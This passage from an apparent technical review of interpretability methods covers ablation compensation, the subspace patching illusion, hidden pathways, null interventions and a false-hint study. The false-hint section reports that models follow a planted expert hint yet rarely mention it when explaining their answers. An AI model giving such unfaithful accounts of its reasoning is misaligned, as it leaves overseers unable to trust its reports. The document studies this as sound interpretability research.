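Gaussian noise is mainly of historical interest. A 2022 study of factual recall popularised it as an automatic way of corrupting a prompt. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement and found that the two methods can identify different components as important, and that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used it much recently.

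### Compensation by later layers

After an ablation, a hidden route can conceal an effect as well as create one, as it did in the two-coordinate network. This happened when other heads took over from the three Name Movers. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a 2023 study of this "Hydra effect" found that the backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only about 0.3.

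A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Path patching can separate the component's direct effect from the response of later layers. It lets the ablation reach the output directly while later components keep their original inputs. The difference between this direct effect and the ordinary ablation effect is an estimate of how much the later layers compensate.

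Compensation by other components does not explain every gap between a component's direct contribution and its effect when patched. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studies reward models, which score a language model's answers with a single number. On one pair of answers, the last MLP in a 32-layer model had the largest direct contribution to the score, 5.60, but almost no effect when patched. Nadaf attributes such gaps to parallel paths that compensate. But only a normalisation and the final scoring step come after the last MLP, so no later component could have made up the loss. The patching code may be responsible. It patches only the positions that both answers have, so if the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its original MLP output, and the model computes the score from that token.

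### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the components of the two activations along it, patching from run A into run B gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

Many researchers find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the output that the claim predicts. The training depends only on the output, so the resulting direction may produce it through any mechanism.

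Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. The misleading direction is the sum of two others:

1. A disconnected direction differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output. MLP layers have plenty of these. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and then compresses them back to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the expanded layer vanish in the compression.
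2. A dormant direction could change the output, but has practically the same value on both prompts.
3. Adding the two and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a direction that differs between the prompts and can also change the output.

With the disconnected coordinate written first, let run A have the activation (1, 0) and run B (−1, 0). The combined direction is $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so $p_A - p_B = \sqrt{2}$, and the patched activation is

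$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The dormant coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 in both runs. Patching along either original direction alone would have done nothing, because the disconnected direction has no effect and the dormant one has the same value in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. Using DAS, they found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names in IOI, even though Wang and colleagues had concluded that this layer plays a negligible part in the circuit. A similar effect in factual recall may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not appear to store it.

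They don't reject the method altogether. On the same task, they also found a direction that does encode name position and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They consider patching in the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

The same algebra has another interpretation, in which the layer contains two signals that both carry the variable but cancel each other out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

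### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and patches along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

Their counterexample uses Makelov and colleagues' own toy network. An input $x$ produces three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The third value carries the signal, so $(0, 0, 1)$ is a genuine direction. Patching along it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output to 5, as it should. But part of this direction is disconnected in the technical sense. The genuine direction therefore fails the test, because removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4,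 0.2)$, and patching with this vector raises the output only to 1.8, or 20% of the original effect.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1. Patching along the rescaled vector gives exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes the test, contrary to their claim that rescaling would make the failure worse. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes. The output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and the test always ends up patching along that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works on a real MLP layer, where hundreds of directions affect the output.

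Their broader point doesn't depend on the example. Earlier layers can write to directions that the next layer ignores, so part of a faithful representation may well lie in those directions. Finding that a direction has a disconnected part therefore does not prove that the direction is spurious.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. After patching along the MLP directions, the model gave the predicted answer in only 0.0 to 4.2% of cases, compared with 91.6% accuracy on the task. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the logit difference fell, which can be a lot without the other name getting the higher logit. The low rate makes these directions poor examples of successful control, but the algebraic problem remains, because a direction can still change the output through a dormant route. Whether that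 undermines a claim depends on whether the claim is about controlling the model or about its normal mechanism.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an activation divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution, and they looked for divergence in three common intervention methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the difference between two groups' average activations and, in a separate test, replaced activations with SAE reconstructions. For the third method, they replicated an earlier DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared natural and edited activations by earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points must travel to turn one set into the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two natural samples. The SAE reconstructions diverged even when no feature had been edited.

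Divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that the later computation ignores. Formally, a shift $v$ is harmless to a computation $\psi$ on a set of activations $X$ if

$$\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } X.$$

An intervention that shifts activations away from their natural values is pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs. Whether the shift is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A shift that leaves the final output unchanged is harmless to a claim about the output, but may invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

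One of Grant and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. A small network detects class A if any of three ReLU units is active, and the third is silent on all natural inputs. Class B has two natural activations, and patching either one by adding the average difference between the classes makes the network report class A. In one case, the patched activation turns on only the third unit. In the other, it turns on only the first unit, as some natural members of class A do. Only the first case fits the paper's description of the patch as crossing the boundary solely through the third unit. Both patched activations are the same distance from their nearest natural neighbours in class A ($\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$), so distance can't distinguish them.

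Grant and colleagues suggest projecting edited activations back into the region that the natural ones span. Here, the projection sends both edited activations to the same point, where the network no longer outputs class A. It would therefore discard the successful edit that used a normal unit along with the one that did not.

An intervention can do damage that appears only in contexts other than the one tested. Grant and colleagues extended this network with a context value and a class C. An edit that produced class A in one context then produced class C in another, where the unedited network would not have. They call this a dormant behavioural change. An audit cannot test every context, but it can repeat the intervention in several.

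#### A loss that keeps edits closer to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the training of DAS, called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the variable values the patch should create. If that average is $h_{CL}$ and the patched activation is $\hat h$, the loss is

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}).$$

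On the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering DAS's accuracy. A modified version applies the loss separately to each subspace that is supposed to carry a variable, and can replace the usual training objective. On simulated data with ten classes, this version reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Its directions also transferred better to classes absent from training.

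That makes the loss useful, but it reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways, and that they have no general method for recognising pernicious divergence.

### Mahalanobis distance and a threshold of 2

Ordinary distance is a poor measure of how unusual an activation is. In the two-coordinate network, the natural activation (1, 1) and the impossible one (1, −1) are equally far from the average, (0, 0). Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the data vary in each direction:

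$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}.$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\mu$ is the mean of the natural activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. With one coordinate, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the two coordinates can differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, then (1, 1) has a distance of about 1 and (1, −1) a distance of about 14.

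The distance grows with the number of dimensions because every dimension adds to it. For $d$-dimensional data, the average of $D^2$ is $d$. A typical activation in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream therefore has a distance of about $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$, so a fixed threshold has to account for the number of dimensions.

Nadaf's reward-lens library includes a patching tool that flags any activation with $D > 2$. The paper says this threshold is in standard deviations, but it uses the formula above, which doesn't divide by $\sqrt{d}$. The reward models the paper tests have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical natural activation has a distance of 64. If the code follows the paper, the tool flags practically every activation, including unedited ones.

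The tool then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in reward, and harmless otherwise. With every patch flagged, the label depends only on the size of the effect, so the tool would report the components that matter most as spurious.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ would correct the scale, but 2 would still be a poor threshold. For Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, $D$ has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all natural activations fall between 62 and 66. A better threshold would be a high percentile of $D$, such as the 99th, over natural activations that the team did not use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. With 4,096 or fewer samples, the estimated covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional activation has no inverse, so the team has to reduce the dimensions or regularise the matrix before computing $D$.

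Even a well-calibrated distance can miss a drastic edit. Suppose an intervention pushes a typical activation six standard deviations along one direction. $D^2$ rises from 4,096 to about 4,132, and $D$ from 64 to 64.3, which is well within the natural variation, so it makes sense to check the edited direction by itself as well. In Zavattari and colleagues' over-asking study, the stronger dose overshoots the average of the acting episodes by design, so an auditor would want to know how many natural activations reach the resulting value.

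### Planted pathways as ground truth

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway, so nobody can score a detector. Liu and Chen solved this by planting pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A planted unit computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer, $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly larger than the highest value of $u\cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and only an intervention can switch it on. Each test model had 24 of them.

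The prompts came from two tasks, choosing "are" or "is" after a noun and choosing "he" or "she". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, including full patches, average differences and DAS, and compared the output of each with the planted pathways switched on and off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeded with the pathways on but the answer flipped with them off.

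The pathways fall into four families. The first adds new units, the second drives one existing neuron very hard, and the third spreads the drive over 64 neurons. All three can push single units outside their normal range. The fourth, called "in-range", spreads the drive over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

The existing detectors measure distance at the edited site. Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests what happens afterwards. It reruns the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears:

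$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}.$$

In the two-coordinate network, the ReLU unit's natural range contains only 0. Clamping the unit to 0 moves $y$ from 1 back to −1, which removes the whole effect.

The table gives the range of AUROC scores across models and tasks for picking out wrong-mechanism successes from all successes, where 0.5 is guessing.

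| Detector | Single units out of range | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test for harmful divergence | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers, without clamping | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC, clamping each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
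| HPC, projecting onto similar natural activations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation scored below 0.5 for every model and every kind of pathway. Interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through the genuine one. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, whereas the model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit. Choosing interventions that stay close to natural activations could therefore favour those that work through the wrong mechanism.

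The high HPC scores call for some caution, as Liu and Chen acknowledge. HPC looks for units outside their range, and three of the four families produce such units. For newly added units, clamping is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. The in-range pathways are the more informative test, and no detector handled them reliably across models.

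#### What the experiment adds to the dispute over DAS

When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly through the planted units. This supports Makelov and colleagues' concern that optimisation will use such routes where they exist. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 8% in GPT-2 to as much as 76% in Qwen. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual downstream activity cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from between 94 and 98% to between 87 and 89%.

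The experiment cannot show how often hidden pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their normal range. The exception was a form of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. On the verb task in Qwen, 49 of its 154 successes looked suspicious when only one main component and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded.

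Liu and Chen tested the same criterion on models with planted pathways. It caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in which single units left their range, but at most 2.6% of the others. The low rate in ordinary models is therefore reassuring only about wrong-mechanism successes in which single units leave their range.

### Measurements for an audit

An audit should measure how far an edited activation is from natural activations that already have the value the edit is supposed to create, and report that distance as a percentile of the distances among those natural activations. This catches gross errors, such as a steering vector ten times too long. It can't establish whether an intervention is valid, because a small departure from natural activations may be enough to switch on a hidden unit, while a large one may not affect the later layers.

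More direct evidence comes from later layers, where the team should record which units leave their natural range, clamp them, and report how much of the effect remains. Clamping is itself an intervention, and later layers may compensate for it, which would distort the estimate. Liu and Chen's version also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway through attention or another token position. To make claims about those parts of the network, the team has to measure them too.

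To support a claim based on ablation, the team should measure the direct effect as well as the total effect, and repeat the ablation with a second kind of replacement value. If zero ablation destroys a behaviour but resampling from similar prompts does not, the component may only be supplying a constant that later layers depend on. If an effect vanishes once the downstream units return to their normal range, the team can still report that the intervention controls the output, but that experiment provides no evidence that the model normally works this way.

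## Comparing an intervention with matched null interventions

Almost any change to a language model's activations affects its output, so a changed output alone is weak evidence that the edited direction carries the variable in the claim. In an experiment on narratives, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers an OLMo model towards and away from social events, using a direction from a probe. A random direction also lowered the rate of social events, by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and 7.81 at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the probe's direction raised the rate by about 17 points when steering towards social events and lowered it by about 24 when steering away, compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, it raised the rate by 23.70 points and lowered it by 17.78. The comparison with no steering makes the model look easier to steer away from social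 events than towards them, and the comparison with the random direction reverses this.

Eftekharizadeh therefore defines the specificity of an intervention by subtraction:

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(\text{real}) - \Delta(\text{null}),$$

where Δ is the effect on the chosen output measure. The null has to come from the same procedure as the real intervention, with the same site, prompts, fitting code and type of edit, but without information about the claimed variable. Whatever the procedure does by itself then appears in both terms and cancels. No null matches the real intervention in every respect, so the auditor also has to measure the differences that remain.

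| Null intervention | What it rules out if it has little effect | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | any push of this size would do | the network is less sensitive to random directions |
| Random direction matched to the activation covariance | any push along the usual directions of variation would do | the prompts or the fitting procedure produced the effect |
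| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | the prompts and fitting procedure suffice without the labels | a confound that goes with the real labels |
| Components matched for layer and general importance | disturbing any equally important components would do | the components carry a confounded variable |
| Activation from an unrelated input | any foreign activation would do | some other difference between the inputs |

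The nulls for directions are ordered from weak to strong. The last two rows are for ablation and patching, where there may be no direction to scramble.

### Null directions

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses the most common null, random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. It steers a model from one language to another in a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. In a space that large, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$, so the random vectors contain almost none of the steering direction.

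A random direction contains little of anything the network uses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* argues that a random direction disturbs the model less than a real one of the same length, which makes the real one look more distinctive than it is. The auditor can check this by measuring how much each direction disturbs the model. In the earthquake study, Zhou added a direction for fear to the model's activations, and the model flagged 18 more of the 37 unsafe buildings. A random direction of equal length added two, and a happiness direction built in the same way added one. The random direction disturbed the model enough for a fair comparison, because it reduced the model's ability to separate unsafe buildings from the others slightly more than the fear direction did. But Zhou tested only one random direction, and another might have behaved differently.

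A covariance-matched null is a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of the model's real activations, so it tends to point along directions in which those activations vary most. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) applies the idea to whole activations. It moves 1,000 of them towards random points drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations, and towards real activations from other prompts. Both kinds of target were about 40 units away on average.

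Moving an activation towards a target also partly erases the original activation, because the direction $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$ contains its negative. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that such directions change the output more than comparable ones without that component. Using them as the null would make an ordinary feature direction look weaker than it should.

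To build a scrambled-label null, the team assigns the labels at random, fits a new direction to the same activations with the same code, and intervenes along it. This null detects effects of the prompt choice or the fitting procedure, which the two random nulls miss. Like the random labels used to check probes, it can't detect a confound such as "keys".

Some claims pass all of these comparisons. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests contrastive activation addition, which adds the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Over 109 combinations of settings, the behaviour moved in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (interval 0.105 to 0.144). The effect stayed near zero for random directions of the same length, for directions from scrambled labels, and for a third null that matched how much the edit disturbed the model's output on unrelated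 prompts.

### Nulls for components and patched activations

Zhou also looked for individual neurons that help the model recognise fear in photographs, and selected 256. Setting them to zero cut the recognition of fearful scenes by 0.129, or nine of 70 images. Zhou compared this with four nulls, each drawn 20 times:

- 256 random neurons from the same set of layers;
- random neurons with the same number in each layer;
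- neurons from the same layer whose average activation was within 10% of that of the neuron they stood in for, or the nearest available;
- neurons chosen by rerunning the entire selection procedure on scrambled labels.

The averages were close to zero, and none of the 95% ranges extended beyond about 0.05, which is equivalent to between three and four images. The last null is the strictest because the selection procedure, which combined four rankings with a choice of how many neurons to keep, was elaborate enough that it could have produced an "emotion circuit" from noise.

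The third null, sometimes called energy matching, is meant to remove as much signal as the real knockout, but it does so only approximately. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by a vector of output weights to the residual stream, so two neurons with equal activations can add very different amounts. Matching the length of the vector each neuron adds would come closer to removing the same amount of signal.

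Null sets of the same size as the tested set can still differ from it in importance. Some components matter for producing any fluent text, and ablating them will disturb nearly every output measure. An auditor can estimate this general importance by ablating each component on unrelated text and recording the rise in prediction loss, then draw null sets whose total rise is similar to the tested set's. Eftekharizadeh's framework calls for such a null, but the experiment used one matched only on layer and kind of component.

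For activation patching, an activation from an unrelated input shows how much the output moves whatever the patch contains. A stricter null comes from a run that is identical except for the value of the claimed variable. If patches carrying the values $X$ and $X'$ have effects $\Delta_X$ and $\Delta_{X'}$, they divide into a generic part and a specific part:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_X + \Delta_{X'}}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_{X'} - \Delta_X}{2}.$$

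Only $C$ depends on the variable. The two patches in the false-hint study moved the output by 0.194 and 0.189, so $G$ was 0.1915 and $C$ was −0.0025.

### The false-hint study

Eftekharizadeh's study, published in September 2026, applies this logic to three common kinds of evidence. It uses 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The false hint reads "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)". Every model also answers each question without the hint, because models sometimes choose X anyway. The three main models did so about 22% of the time, and the increases reported below exclude this baseline.

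| Model | Rise in choosing the hinted option | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

The prompt then gives X as the model's answer and continues "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model writes up to 48 tokens. Eftekharizadeh counted mentions unusually carefully, reading every explanation that a keyword search had flagged and then screening the rest for missed cases. Among 8,464 explanations from four models, the search had missed only eight mentions, seven of them because the text stopped just before the relevant noun.

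To test whether the explanation draws on the hint, Eftekharizadeh measured the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. Let $p$ be those probabilities in the normal run, $p^*$ the probabilities after an edit, and $p'$ the probabilities when the prompt's hint names a different wrong option, $X'$. With $u = \log p' - \log p$, the effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{(p^* - p)\cdot u}{(p' - p)\cdot u}.$$

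An effect of 1 means that the edit moved the prediction as far as really changing the hint would.

#### Important components

One estimator ranked the model's components by their effect and tested whether a few accounted for most of the total effect. In earlier work with a more explicit hint, the method had succeeded on the answering run. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the hint's effect, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers.

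On the explaining run, the top 24 did 2.42 times as well as the random set, but on separate questions the ratio fell to 1.85, below the required 2. Eftekharizadeh also rescored the successful case on the answering run, summing the effect over the whole text instead of measuring it at one position. The ratio dropped from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the full effect. The method can therefore miss a pathway it had already found, so its failure on the explaining run is weak evidence that no pathway exists there.

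#### Patches from the answering run

The second estimator was the patching experiment whose effect of 0.19 had come from misaligned prompts. Eftekharizadeh replaced the faulty comparison prompt with one of equal length, which said that the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". With the new prompt, the generic part of the effect was −0.0051, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.035. The paper's main text describes this part as clearly nonzero, but the interval includes zero. The remaining effect was too small to detect in either part.

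The generic part was clearly nonzero in another comparison, where the expert recommended "(Z)", an option that did not exist. $G$ was −0.0534, about ten times as large, while $C$ was +0.0012 and indistinguishable from zero. The recommendation changed the computation without giving the explaining run any information about the option named in the hint. An auditor who used this as the main comparison and reported only the total effect could easily have claimed a successful transfer.

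#### A recovered direction

The main estimator looked for directions that distinguish the options. It describes the activation for question $i$ with a hint naming option $c$ as

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

where $\alpha_i$ belongs to the question, $\beta_c$ to the option and $\varepsilon_{ic}$ is noise. Subtracting the activations for two hints on the same question removes $\alpha_i$ and leaves $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$ plus noise. From many such differences, least squares gives an estimate of each option's effect, and $v$ is the estimated difference $\beta_{X'} - \beta_X$ scaled to length 1. Eftekharizadeh always fitted $v$ on other questions than the one under test.

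The study edits the activation at the last token of the answering prompt in two ways. Erasing sets the component along $v$ to zero, and replacing sets it to the value it has when the hint names $X'$. The study repeats both edits with each of two nulls in place of $v$, one covariance-matched and one from scrambled labels.

A result had to meet three conditions to pass. The interval for the real effect had to exclude zero. The null's effect had to be less than half the size of the real one, even at the upper end of its 95% interval. And the null's effect had to lie within ±0.10. The third condition was almost certain to be met, since the largest real effect in the study was 0.0028.

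| Model and edit | Real direction | Scrambled labels | Covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, erasing | 0.0000 | −0.0019 | +0.0046 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasing | +0.0028 | +0.0019 | −0.0007 |

The null figures are averages over three seeds. In Qwen3-1.7B, erasing a random direction had a larger effect than erasing the direction that encoded the hint. In Qwen3-8B, the replacement intervention had an effect whose interval excluded zero, but it was only about 0.01% of the effect of changing the hint.

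In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted directions explained 95% of the variation between hints ($R^2 = 0.95$), and erasing them had an effect whose interval ran from 0.0022 to 0.0035. The effect exceeded the covariance-matched null in all three seeds, but the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76% of it. If the covariance-matched null had been the only control, the subtraction would have supported a claim that the explanation uses the hint.

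That leaves 24 to 39%, or 0.0007 to 0.0011, as the specific effect. This remainder is small, but its interval excluded zero in two of the three seeds. The result failed because the null's share exceeded the limit. Most of the measured effect appears not to depend on the hint's labels, but there is weak evidence that a small part does.

Eftekharizadeh says that the covariance-matched null alone would not have rejected the result. This is true of the subtraction, but the result met the half-size condition against that null in only one seed. The condition ignores the sign of the effect, so a null that pushes the output the opposite way still counts as reproducing part of the effect. An auditor who uses such a limit should treat null effects with the opposite sign separately.

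All of these effects are tiny, perhaps partly because of the design. The edit changes one direction at one token, but the hint stays in the prompt and is still available to the explaining run, so a model could rely heavily on the hint and show almost no effect here.

#### The fourth model

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same test on Llama-3.2-1B, where the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by only 29.7 points. The directions were still easy to fit ($R^2$ = 0.94), so how well they encoded the hint did not match how strongly the hint influenced the answer. Erasing had no clear effect. Replacing had an effect of +0.00047 (interval +0.00020 to +0.00075). This effect exceeded both nulls in all three seeds and met every condition.

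This is a pass under the registered rule, but two things limit what it means. First, the real edits were much larger than the null edits. Second, changing the hint changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion. If that answer is (B), a hint naming (B) agrees with it and a hint naming (D) contradicts it, so the output might respond to the agreement rather than to the option named. A study could separate the two by comparing hints naming (C) and (D) while the answer stays (B), so that both disagree.

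Llama-3.2-1B passed, although its real direction had a larger effect than the scrambled one by only 0.00036 to 0.00039. That is about half or less of the difference in Llama-3.2-3B, which failed. A rule based on ratios can accept a tiny effect because its null is even smaller, and reject a larger effect, so the audit should report the difference as well as the ratio.

### Recording the size of each edit

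Two directions of length 1 can produce edits of very different sizes when erased, because the size of each edit depends on how much of the activation lies along that direction. For example, if the activation is $h = (6, 1)$, erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 6, while erasing (0, 1) removes only 1.

It is therefore worth logging the edit itself, $\lVert h' - h\rVert$, for every prompt and every null. For Eftekharizadeh's two interventions this is

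$$m_{\text{erase}} = |h\cdot v|, \qquad m_{\text{replace}} = |(h_{X'} - h_X)\cdot v|,$$

where $h_X$ and $h_{X'}$ are the activations under the two hints. The table shows the size of the null edits as a multiple of the real ones.

| Model and edit | Scrambled labels | Covariance-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, erasing | 0.79–1.10 | 0.79–1.10 |
| Qwen3-8B, erasing | 1.5–1.7 | 3.3–3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, erasing | 0.83–1.04 | about 1.9 |
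| Llama-3.2-1B, erasing | 0.88–1.23 | 0.83–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, replacing | 0.355–0.385 | 0.077–0.087 |

The scrambled-label result in Llama-3.2-3B remains valid because the null edits were about as large as the real ones. In Qwen3-8B, the null edits were larger than the real ones, which may explain why they had larger effects.

When replacing, the edit depends on how the activation differs between the two hints. That difference points almost exactly along the real direction, because the study used it to find the direction, so any null that points elsewhere makes a smaller edit. The null edits were under half the size of the real ones in the other three models too.

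We can estimate how much the size of the edit matters for the pass in Llama-3.2-1B. If an effect grew in proportion to the size of the edit, the scrambled null would have produced about 36 to 39% of the real effect and the covariance-matched null about 8 to 9%. They produced 16 to 23% and 1 to 4% respectively. On that assumption, size accounts for some of the real direction's advantage but not all of it. But effects may not grow in proportion to size. The proper test, which Eftekharizadeh deferred, is to compare edits of equal size.

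The random directions in the over-asking study had the same weakness, since they barely moved the activations.

### The signal left in a scrambled direction

A defender of the claim about Llama-3.2-3B could object that scrambling the labels leaves some of the real signal in place. Subtracting the scrambled-label result would then remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

The objection is sound in principle. Suppose a team has 20 prompts with a property and 20 without it, and uses the difference between the two average activations as its direction. The team then shuffles the labels. By chance, 12 of the prompts with the property land in one group and 8 in the other. The difference between the new averages still contains $(12-8)/20 = 20\%$ of the real difference. Averaging removes most of the noise, so after scaling to length 1, the real signal can make up a substantial part of the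 null direction.

The effect of this leftover signal on the result depends on the type of edit. When researchers steer by adding a direction, a scrambled direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so the leftover signal cancels over many draws. The near-zero averages in *How Far Can You Steer?* are consistent with this. The signal does not cancel when researchers erase or replace a component, because erasing along $v$ is the same edit as erasing along $-v$.

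In the false-hint study, the leftover signal could be substantial. The scrambled fit uses the same activation differences, and 95% of their variation comes from the options. The scrambled directions therefore lie mostly in the small space that encodes which option the hint named, which has at most six dimensions for seven options. The edit sizes for replacing measure the overlap between the scrambled and real directions. Because the activation difference points along the real direction, the ratio of the null edit to the real one is roughly the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is about 0.37 in Llama-3.2-1B. An edit along the scrambled direction then reproduces about $0.37^2 \approx 14\%$ of the real edit. This is close to the 16 to 23% of the effect that this null produced, so the null's effect in that model may be mostly leftover signal.

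The same reasoning gives a rough correction for Llama-3.2-3B. Let $T$ be the share of the real effect that is specific to the hint, and let the null keep a fraction $q$ of that share along with all of the generic effect. The null then reproduces $r = qT + (1 - T)$ of the total, so

$$T = \frac{1-r}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0$ this gives the original 24 to 39%. The null's replacement edits in this model were less than half the size of the real ones, so $q$ is below about $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and the specific share rises to at most 32 to 52%. The correction assumes that effects add linearly and that only the part along the real direction is specific. If other directions in the option space also carry the hint's influence, the null retains more and the specific share is higher.

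The objection weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it, since about half of the effect or more still appears to be generic. An auditor should treat the subtracted value as a cautious estimate. A team could also remove the option space from the scrambled direction and report both nulls. This modified null has the opposite weakness, because it may point in a direction to which the network hardly responds at all.

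Scrambling can also change other features of the fit. Eftekharizadeh relabelled each question independently, so the scrambled data contained three to four times as many different pairs of options as the real data. In a check of 3,000 scrambles, this never made the null harder to fit, but the two fits differed in structure.

### Sham runs and perturbations of equal impact

A sham intervention goes through every step of the experiment except the edit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses shams to test whether eight models can detect changes to their own activations. It asks each model whether something in its computation has changed, after a real edit and after a sham on the same question.

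Without the shams, a model that always said yes would detect 100% of the edits. The study therefore compares the hit rate $H$ on edited runs with the false-alarm rate $F$ on shams:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, whichever answer it is. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reported no change on essentially every trial. Over 11,216 pairs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007, which is indistinguishable from guessing for any practical purpose.

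If a model had succeeded, it might only have detected that something was disrupting its output. To control for this, the study's other null uses a random direction, scaled until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the real edit does. The scaling worked for Qwen2.5-7B, with a divergence of 0.231 for the null and 0.234 for the real edit. For Mistral-7B, the null's divergence was about 40% too high, at 0.080 against 0.057. The other six models had only random directions of length 1. The paper reports these limitations, which matter little for a negative result, but a positive result would have been convincing only for Qwen2.5-7B.

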